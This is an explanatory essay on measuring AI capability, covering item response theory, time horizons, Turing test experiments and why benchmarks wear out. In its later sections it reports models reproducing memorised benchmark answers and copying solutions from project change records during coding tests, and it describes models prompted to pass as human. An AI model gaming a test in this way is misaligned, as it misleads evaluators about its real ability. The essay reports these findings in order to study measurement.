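# Pass/fail tests and graded scales for measuring AI capability: from the Turing test to time horizons

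## Pass marks, scores and scales

Measuring AI capability means giving an artificial intelligence system tasks and recording what it can do and how well. Developers use the results to compare models, and companies and governments use them to decide when a system needs extra safeguards. Some tests are pass/fail. The best known is the Turing test, which a machine passes if a human judge, conversing by text, cannot reliably tell it from a person. Others give a score that can keep rising as systems improve. METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes one called the time horizon, which measures ability by the length of task a system can complete. Both kinds start from a record of successes and failures, and a few ideas, mostly from educational testing, explain how they relate.

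Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that produce text, computer code or actions on a computer. Developers train them in stages, two of which matter for measurement. In pretraining, the model processes what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts at billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict text it has not seen. Later, in reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for outputs they want, such as a correct proof or a working program, and penalise it for others.

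### From answers to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard benchmark in the early years of language models, has multiple-choice questions on subjects from astronomy to international law. Test designers call each question or task an item.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) break an evaluation into three steps: select the items, score the model on each, and combine the item scores into one figure. Accuracy, the usual figure, is the simplest case. It uses every item, gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and takes the mean, so a model that answers 640 of 1,000 items correctly scores 64%.

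Evaluators choose how to score each task and how much weight to give it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) included some tasks that are naturally scored on a continuous scale. They converted each of those scores into a success or a failure, using a pass mark for each task that represents human performance. They also gave each task a weight of one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts four times as much as a lone task, whereas in a plain average it would count sixteen times as much.

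The resulting percentage has a floor above zero and a ceiling below 100%. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that random guessing on MMLU's questions earns 25%, and errors in about 6.5% of the questions put the practical maximum near 93%. When MMLU appeared in 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% and the older GPT-2 scored 32.4%. If each model guessed blindly whenever it did not know the answer, GPT-3 knew about 25% of the answers and GPT-2 about 10%, a far wider gap than the raw scores suggest. The average also does not show where a model went wrong, a complaint that Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* makes about benchmarks in general. For example, two models that score 50% may have failed on opposite halves of the test.

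### Turning a score into a yes or a no

A pass mark is the score that separates a pass from a fail. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, a guide by Zieky and Perie from the American testing organisation ETS, describes how schools set one, and states that "no purely objective methods exist." Policymakers first state what decision the pass mark will be used for. A panel, ideally of 10 to 15 people who know the subject and the students, then judges what a sufficient performance looks like, for example by estimating how likely a hypothetical group of students would be to answer each question correctly. Policymakers may still change the panel's figure, because they would rather pass a doubtful candidate than fail one, or because scores fluctuate by chance and some people near the pass mark would be misclassified.

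Candidates with the same knowledge of law can pass or fail the American bar examination, which law graduates take in order to practise, depending on where and when they sit it. The NCBE, the body responsible for the test, lists pass marks from 260 to 270 across jurisdictions for the older form of the exam, which most places are replacing between 2026 and 2028. A score of 265 passes in Minnesota and fails in New York. Iowa lowered its mark from 266 to 260 with the July 2026 exam, so a 262 passes there from that sitting on but would have failed before.

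### Ability, difficulty and the logistic curve

A percentage mixes up how able the system is with how hard the questions happen to be. Item response theory, a statistical model that exam designers developed in the 1950s and 1960s and still use for admissions tests, separates the two by placing test-takers and items on one shared scale. Each test-taker has a position on the scale, its ability, and each item has one too, its difficulty. The chance p of a correct answer depends on the distance between them:

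p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

The positive number a, which testing specialists call discrimination, sets how steeply the chance of success, p, rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. The graph of p against ability is the logistic curve, an S shape that is nearly flat when p is close to zero, steepest in the middle and nearly flat again when p is close to one. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half whatever the value of a, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker gets it right half the time.

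The formula is easier to use when written in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal exp(a(ability − difficulty)), where a is the steepness. With a steepness of 1, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A system with a 50% chance of success on an item rises to 73% with one more unit of ability, 88% with a second and 95% with a third, so each equal step in ability adds less to the score than the one before.

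Success rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/a units of ability, so when the steepness a is ten times greater, that range is ten times narrower. The same holds for whole benchmarks with a curve of this shape. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that a steep curve suggests a benchmark will saturate quickly, meaning that leading systems will soon score too near the maximum for it to separate them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the model to eight benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer, and found that steepness varied roughly tenfold between items within each benchmark.

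### Where a test is informative

A model that is very bad at a benchmark scores 0%, and so does one that is extremely bad, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, observe. At the other end, a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Item response theory puts a figure on this. The information that one item gives about a test-taker's ability is

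a²p(1 − p)

and the more information a test collects, the more precise its estimate of ability. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099. An item that a system passes 99% of the time therefore gives about 25 times less information than one it passes half the time, and the same goes for an item it passes 1% of the time.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Information (a = 1) | Items needed to equal one at the system's own level |
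|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |

If the answers are independent, the information from the items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. A hundred items of steepness 1 whose difficulty matches the system's ability give a standard error of about 0.2 units. If the items are so easy that the system passes each one 99% of the time, the standard error is about one unit.

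Because a is squared in the formula, an item ten times as steep as another gives a hundred times the information at its own difficulty. Dropping items with low steepness can also remove faulty ones, since Hofmann and colleagues found that many such items had wrong answer keys. But keeping only the steepest items is risky because steepness is itself an estimate, and AI evaluators usually have many items and few models to estimate it from. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* split its models into two halves and fitted each half separately. The 25 steepest items kept only 28% of their fitted steepness on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised those figures to 68% and 76%, so some of the apparent steepness was still due to chance.

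The most useful test items also change as a system improves. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model whose ability rose steadily over 50 checkpoints and calculated how informative each item of HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, was as the model improved. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end. They then built a test that chooses each next item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability, as some computerised exams for people do. On MMLU, its scores were steadier than those from a random sample of questions and better predicted results on a related benchmark, with fifty times fewer items.

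Designers of a fixed test have to choose in advance between precision and range. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the trade-off with a test of 1,000 questions. If the questions are about equally difficult, they measure very precisely, but only for systems near that level. Spreading the difficulty widely covers a longer range but leaves few questions at any one point, so every reading is noisy. The essay estimates the error in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI fits across many benchmarks. The error is 0.75 points for a model scoring 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 4 points for a model scoring 95%. That fivefold increase is probably too large, because it assumes that scores scatter equally everywhere, and the essay acknowledges that they scatter less near 0% and 100%. If luck on independent questions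 of equal difficulty were the only noise, the error would grow about 2.3 times.

### Orders of magnitude and logarithmic axes

The tasks that Kwa and colleagues collected take people from one second to about thirty hours, or 108,000 seconds. That range spans five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a chart with a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts of time, cannot show it usefully. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one second to ten is as long as the step from one hour to ten. The table places five of the paper's example tasks on an axis one metre long that ends at thirty hours.

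| Task | Time for a person | Position on a linear axis | Position on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 0.003 cm | 9 cm |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 0.06 cm | 35 cm |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 0.5 cm | 54 cm |
| Write a script that converts data between formats | 56 minutes | 3 cm | 70 cm |
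| Rewrite a tool for testing trades so that it runs about 30 times faster | 8 hours | 27 cm | 89 cm |

On the linear axis, the first four tasks fall within the first three centimetres. On the logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up six centimetres, so the metre covers about 17 doublings. When a logarithmic axis is plotted against time, a quantity that doubles at a regular pace appears as a straight line. Lee reads METR's well-known chart of AI progress this way.

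Extending a logarithmic chart to longer tasks is easy, but measuring performance on those tasks is harder. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carries a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This follows from the information formula, because the collection has few tasks hard enough that the strongest systems fail them. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more out of 228, and it had timed people on only five of those 31.

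### Ranking, measuring and deciding

An ordinal scale only ranks, so a higher figure means more of something, but the size of the gap between two figures has no meaning. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences. A logarithmic axis spaces tenfold steps equally, but those steps may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes on METR's tasks is much easier for AI systems than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

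A pass mark needs only a ranking that is right near the cut, and anyone who has to make a decision, such as whether to license a lawyer or release a model, will end up drawing a line somewhere. But reducing a score to pass or fail loses information. Medical researchers have long faced this problem, because many of their tests return a continuous value that a doctor must turn into "ill" or "healthy". *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* accepts that decisions require categories, but warns that dividing a continuous measurement into categories discards information, most of all when there are only two.

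*A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* works through an example in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. One person in five has the disease, and the test values of ill and healthy people form two overlapping bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. With the best possible cutoff, a positive or negative result gives 0.071 bits on average. On the same assumptions, the exact test value gives about 0.106 bits, so even the best cutoff loses about a third of the information.

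Reporting capability as a number requires assumptions too. Ho and colleagues assume that a single figure captures a model's capability. They call this over-simplified, but they do it because it lets them compare about 200 models. Hofmann and colleagues tried fitting one ability per model across six benchmarks and got worse results than when they fitted a separate ability for each benchmark. For any published measure of AI capability, it therefore matters how much information is lost by reporting a rising quantity as a pass or a fail, and what assumptions are needed to report it as a number.

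## The Turing test as a pass/fail measurement

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and computing pioneer, proposed his test in 1950 without giving a pass mark. Researchers who have run it have had to choose one, along with the length of the conversation, the kind of judge and the instructions to the machine. They have reached opposite verdicts on closely related language models.

### The imitation game

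Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too vague to answer and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman play with an interrogator, who sits in a separate room and knows them only as X and Y. They answer the interrogator's questions in typed text so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, though the man can claim to be doing the same. At the end, the interrogator has to say which is the man and which is the woman.

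A machine then takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. Most later researchers use a simpler version in which a person and a machine both try to convince a judge that they are human.

The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The sample answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing accepted that the game might be unfair to machines. A machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a human, just as a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. But he argued that this objection would not matter if a machine did play the game well.

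Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He offered this as a conjecture about progress and gave no rule for declaring a pass. He was already thinking of the result as a rate, since he had noted earlier in the paper that experimenters could use several interrogators and compile statistics on how often they were right.

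### Settings that decide the verdict

Turing did not say how many games to play before judging a machine, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three rival ways of scoring them. Some writers turn Turing's forecast into a rule, so that a machine passes if interrogators are wrong at least 30% of the time. Others set the threshold at chance, or 50%. A third group follows Turing's own question and compares the result with how often interrogators are wrong when a man imitates a woman.

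In 2014 the University of Reading used the 30% rule to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) argue that the rule misreads Turing's forecast. They add that Goostman was presented as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the jury more tolerant of its limited conversation.

The length of the conversation and the skill of the judges also matter. The five-minute figure comes from Turing's forecast, not from the rules of the game. Turing wrote of an "average interrogator" in 1950 and specified in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. In 1952 he also described a two-party version, in which a jury questions a single contestant. This version is easier to run, but a judge who sees only one contestant can call nearly everyone human. In the three-party version, the judge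 knows that exactly one of the two contestants is a machine and can compare them directly. The last setting is the persona, the character that the experimenters tell the machine to play.

### What the experiments found

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, ran the two-party version with 500 people from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. One group played the human contestants. Each judge in the other four groups chatted for up to five minutes with either OpenAI's GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, ELIZA (a 1960s chatbot that matches keywords and returns stock phrases) or a person. Jones and Bergen prompted the GPT models to play a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes and did not take the game very seriously. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, ELIZA 22% and the real people 67%.

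The researchers decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if judges did no better than chance at identifying it but could identify ELIZA. GPT-4 passed by that rule, because judges took it for a human 54% of the time, with a margin of error from 44% to 63%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. It would also pass by the 30% mark. It did worse than the real people, who were judged human 67% of the time, and the difference is statistically significant.

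Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, which they reported in 2025 and published in a journal as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes and then chose which was the human. In this design 50% has a clear meaning, because a judge who cannot tell the two apart would pick the machine half the time. Over 1,023 games, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it played an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same persona.

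Without the persona, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% and LLaMa to 38%, although the prompt still told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. GPT-4o, tested only without a persona, scored 21%, and ELIZA scored 23%. GPT-4.5 without its persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. A few lines of instruction therefore took GPT-4.5 from failing the test to outscoring the people it was competing with.

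Temtsin and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on a model from the same family. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they tested GPT-4-Turbo in a three-party game with no time limit, and 36 of 37 interrogators (97%) identified it as the machine. They also ran Turing's original game with a man imitating a woman, and 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) identified the man. GPT-4-Turbo failed because interrogators identified it more often than the man, and it would also have failed on the 50% mark.

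Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages judges from probing further, and only 4 of their 74 games ended that quickly. But time is probably not the main reason for the difference. Their games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average. When Jones and Bergen repeated their three-party test with a fixed 15 minutes, judges still chose GPT-5 over the person 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. The studies also used different models and prompts. The New Zealand team told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, in up to two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. GPT-4o without a persona did badly even in five minutes.

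The table gives the main results as the share of judges who identified the machine correctly, so a lower figure is better for the machine.

| Experiment | Machine | Format | Correct identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | GPT-4 with persona | Two-party, 5 minutes | 46% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | GPT-4.5 with persona | Three-party, 5 minutes | 27% |
| Same | GPT-4.5 without persona | Three-party, 5 minutes | 64% |
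| Same | GPT-4o without persona | Three-party, 5 minutes | 79% |
| Same | ELIZA | Three-party, 5 minutes | 77% |
| Same | GPT-5 with persona | Three-party, 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4-Turbo | Three-party, no limit | 97% |

Passing the Turing test in text does not mean a system will pass it in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged dialogues between systems that converse by voice and dialogues between people. No system passed. Listeners identified the dialogues between people as human up to 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

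### What a pass proves

Experiments can show whether a machine fools an average interrogator 30% of the time, but whether such a machine thinks is a conceptual question, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three answers philosophers have given. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, so a machine that passes does think. On the inductive view, a pass is evidence that the machine can imitate the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the response-dependence view, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinking thing.

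A common objection is that the test measures resemblance to people. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, notes that some human behaviour is unintelligent and that some intelligent behaviour, such as doing complicated sums quickly and correctly, is not humanlike. The experiments support the objection. In the three-party study, judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One of the most reliable reasons they gave for judging a contestant human was that the contestant did not know something. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's conclusion that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness." Jones and Bergen do not accept that the models won by simple tricks alone, because in a three-party game a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with.

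The other main objection is that judges are too easy to fool. The winner of the first Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that began in 1991, misled judges partly by imitating human typing errors. ELIZA, which does not understand what people type, beat a real person in 23% of the three-party games. Some of those judges reasoned that an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic. At a Royal Society meeting for the paper's 75th anniversary, reported in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

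The American philosopher Daniel Dennett had answered both objections in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?* He argued that only the unrestricted test, in which the judge may ask anything one could ask a person, however strange, is of theoretical interest. In his view, people who find the test too easy underestimate how much a machine would need to know and understand to pass it. He also warned against what he called cheapened versions. The Loebner Prize was one in its early years, because it confined judges to a single topic that the contestant had chosen. In the foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett called the test a "conversation-stopper" that contests had put to an unintended use, though he thought Turing would not have minded.

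Dennett's defence implies that the pass in the three-party study was of a weak version of the test. The judges were students and paid volunteers who had five or fifteen minutes. They were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for making a language model break its instructions, but few did either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods helped or better judges happened to use them. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on replacing the test, agrees that a serious version needs an examiner with some expertise who is trying to expose the machine. It adds that some questions do not fit into a short chat between strangers, such as how a company should change its product plan after a competitor's announcement the day before.

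A public bet made in 2002 sets stricter terms. Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview one machine and three people, spending two hours with each contestant. The machine has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants by how human they seem, and the machine's median rank has to match or beat that of at least two of the people.

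### Replacing the verdict with a curve

The disputes about length and expertise would matter less if researchers reported the test as a curve. They could plot how often judges identify the machine correctly against the length of the conversation, with a separate line for each level of judge skill. A line that stayed at 50% would mean that judges of that kind never learn to tell the machine from a person. If the line rose, researchers could read off how long a conversation those judges need to be right, for example, 75% of the time.

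Two machines can get the same verdict even if one would become much easier to detect in longer conversations. Suppose every minute of conversation gives the judge an equal and independent amount of evidence, and the judge uses it well. The signal-to-noise ratio then grows with the square root of the time. On the usual bell-curve assumption, a judge who is right 55% of the time after five minutes would be right about 59% of the time after fifteen, 67% after an hour and 81% after four hours. In a five-minute test with 100 games, 55% is too close to 50% to tell apart from guessing, so this machine would pass, as would one that nobody could ever detect. Real judges do not always use the evidence well, however. Those who met GPT-4.5 with its persona were right only 27% of the time, which means they took some of its behaviour as evidence that it was the human, and more conversation of the same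 kind might have made them less accurate.

None of the experiments above measured the whole curve, but some measured parts of it. The cleanest comparison of lengths comes from Jones and Bergen's Prolific participants, because the five-minute and fifteen-minute studies both tested ELIZA and LLaMa with the same persona. Correct identification rose from 35% to 44% for LLaMa and from 73% to 83% for ELIZA. Either rise could be chance, and the two studies used different participants, but both rises are in the expected direction. Even with fifteen minutes, judges picked LLaMa as the human slightly more often than they picked the person.

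Within each study, the judge's accuracy had little relation to the length of the game. Temtsin and colleagues found no effect of duration, and the five-minute study found only a small, statistically insignificant one overall. But judges in both studies could stop when they liked. A judge who spots the machine early ends the game early, so short games include many easy ones, which can hide any benefit of talking longer. Measuring the effect properly would require assigning conversation lengths at random.

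The evidence on judges' skill is mixed. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that judges who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. Their 2024 study found no effect of knowledge, and their three-party study found none that held across both groups of participants. In that study, undergraduates did better than Prolific participants, identifying LLaMa with its persona 55% of the time against 35%. They may have done better because the human contestants were fellow students, who knew the same slang and places to eat on campus. Jones and Bergen suggest further experiments with experts in AI or psychology, rewards for accuracy, practice and feedback, and conversations of an hour or more.

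Tests of software show that a more skilled judge could do better with the same conversations. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) gave various programs 557 pairs of transcripts from the three-party study and asked them to pick the conversation between two people. The original judges had been right on 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right on 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, on 89%. The persona reduced Claude's accuracy from 96% to 59% and the human judges' from 69% to 40%, but barely changed GPTZero's. The programs had one advantage over the human judges, because they came out after the models in the transcripts and may have been trained on text from those models. Accuracy showed no simple trend with conversation length, though there were few very long conversations.

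The closest thing to a graded Turing test so far involves no conversation. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed about 3,800 people a short story involving, for example, deception or irony, and two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. Each judge made a single choice. The researchers reported the results as d′ (d-prime), which measures how well a judge tells two sources apart. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, and in this design an unbiased judge with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time. When asked to find the AI's answer, people scored 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. When asked to find the human's, they scored 1.10 and 0.27.

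People did better than chance in all four cases, so a pass/fail test would have counted all four as failures for the machines without showing how far GPT-5 had closed the gap. Zhao and colleagues could also tell how much of the change came from the text and how much from the judges. A simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation could still separate GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% for GPT-4's. Human judges kept treating long answers as a sign of AI, which had worked for GPT-4 but did not for GPT-5. As a judge, GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks.

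Such a curve would need regular updating, since judges adjust to new models and companies withdraw old ones. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5, which had the highest score at five minutes, before Jones and Bergen ran the fifteen-minute test, so they used GPT-5 instead.

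## Why fixed tests wear out

A benchmark's questions stay the same as AI systems improve, so leading systems eventually answer nearly all of them and the benchmark saturates. A judge in a Turing test can instead learn to ask harder questions. The logistic curve gives a first estimate of how long saturation takes, but it doesn't account for errors in the answer key, leaked answers or the way designers pick questions, which also affect how long a test stays useful.

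### A test's useful life

Suppose all the questions on a test have the same difficulty and the same steepness, a, and the ability of the leading systems rises by g units a year. The odds of a right answer are exp(a(ability − difficulty)), so in t years they grow by a factor of exp(a g t). A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To get from 10% to 90%, the odds have to grow 81-fold, which takes

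t = ln 81/(a g) = 2 ln 9/(a g) ≈ 4.4/(a g) years

With steepness a = 2 and ability growth g = 1.1 per year, the odds of a correct answer grow ninefold each year. The score is 10% at the start, 50% after one year and 90% after two. If ability grows twice as fast, the score goes from 10% to 90% in one year. Doubling the steepness has the same effect, so the questions that measure most precisely wear out soonest.

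Some recent tests have worn out faster than this example. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the test followed the formula, a times g would be about 3.9, and the climb from 10% to 90% would take 13 to 14 months.

A pass/fail result is informative for even less time than a score. Suppose the test has 100 questions and a system needs 50 right answers to pass. A system with an expected score of about 43% passes one time in ten, and a system with an expected score of about 56% passes nine times in ten. Systems below that range fail nearly every attempt, and systems above it pass nearly every attempt. With a = 2 and g = 1.1, the leading systems cross the range in about twelve weeks, while the score stays informative for two years. A longer test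 gives a more reliable result but shortens the period, to about six weeks with 400 questions.

Designers can make a test last longer by varying the difficulty of the questions. If the difficulties cover a range of W units evenly, the score rises almost in a straight line as ability crosses the range. When the range is wide, the score takes about 0.8W/g years to climb from 10% to 90%. But a wide range also makes the test less precise, because few of the questions are near any one system's level. It needs about aW/4 times as many questions to match the precision of a test whose questions are all at that level. The table uses a = 2 and g = 1.1 again.

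| Range of difficulty (units of ability) | Years from 10% to 90% | Questions needed to match 100 at the system's own level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 250 |
| 10 | 7.4 | 500 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 1,000 |

### Wrong answer keys

The formula assumes that a perfect system would score 100%, but faulty questions limit MMLU's practical maximum to about 93%. Coding tests can have the same problem, because the program that marks the answers can be wrong.

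In SWE-bench Verified, a model reads a report of a bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects and changes the code to fix it. Small programs called hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI created the benchmark in August 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older version and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

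That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%. If all 82 were impossible, no system could score above about 84%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95% in June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report on the model. That score on 500 problems requires solving at least 57 of the flawed ones. Either many of the flaws were less serious than the audit indicated, or the model had information about the answers that the problem descriptions did not contain.

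Faulty marking can also push scores up. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Weak tests were the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to an automated review.

### Leaked answers

A model trained on a test's answers may recall them instead of solving the problems. If it has memorised a fifth of the answers and can solve half of the other problems, it scores 60%, and the score alone doesn't show that it memorised any.

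SWE-bench problems come from public code that many AI developers use for training. To check whether models had already seen the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each one for 15 turns, trying different tactics to draw out remembered details. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added this parameter at around that version. These checks show that the models had seen some answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

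Results on new questions give a rough idea of how much leaks raise scores. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 100% for that model and 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that the models had seen these older vulnerabilities in training, so it built a version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Leaks may not explain the whole difference, because recent vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit.

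Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes the records of later changes and blocks internet access.

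### Training towards the test

Developers can fit a model to a test's quirks even if the questions never leak. In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) points out that language researchers were using benchmarks both to train and to test their models. He compares this to a school that drills its students for a particular exam. A high score then proves that a learning method can learn that dataset, but not that the model has the skill.

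His example is visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image. Researchers found that models could perform competitively on the first large dataset without seeing the images, because they could guess many of the answers from the wording of the questions. Other researchers then built a less biased dataset.

Outsiders rarely have direct evidence that a current model was trained towards a test, but they can see changes to the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems have found hard. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize foundation that runs it, does not allow harnesses made specially for the benchmark but does allow general settings available to every customer.

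The settings a test permits can determine whether it looks saturated. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both figures.

### Tests built from failures

Humanity's Last Exam has questions from nearly 1,000 experts in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Its designers tested each question on leading AI models and rejected it if a model answered it correctly, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When they released the exam in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

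Designers make new tests hard to leave room for improvement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch and considers a test that starts at 80% already obsolete. Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, goes further and suggests questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. With the odds of a correct answer growing ninefold a year, scores that start at 80% reach 90% in about four and a half months. Scores that start at 0.1% take about four years to reach 90%, but for just over two of those years they stay below 10%, where models get so few answers right that the test barely separates them.

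Choosing questions that current models fail also makes some of the early gains misleading. If each of four models would answer a question correctly one time in five, all four will miss it 41% of the time, and when they do, it goes into the test. When the same models try it again, they will sometimes get it right without having improved. The screening also favours questions that expose the particular gaps of the models used, and a newer model with different training may not have those gaps.

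### How quickly tests wear out in practice

In *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, Hernández-Orallo (2020) describes a "challenge-solve-and-replace" cycle, which he credits to Schlangen's *Language Tasks and Language Games* (2019). Researchers publish a benchmark, systems soon match human performance on it, often through shortcuts, and researchers replace it with a harder one. For example, SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, a set of language tasks, and StarCraft II replaced StarCraft as a game for AI to play.

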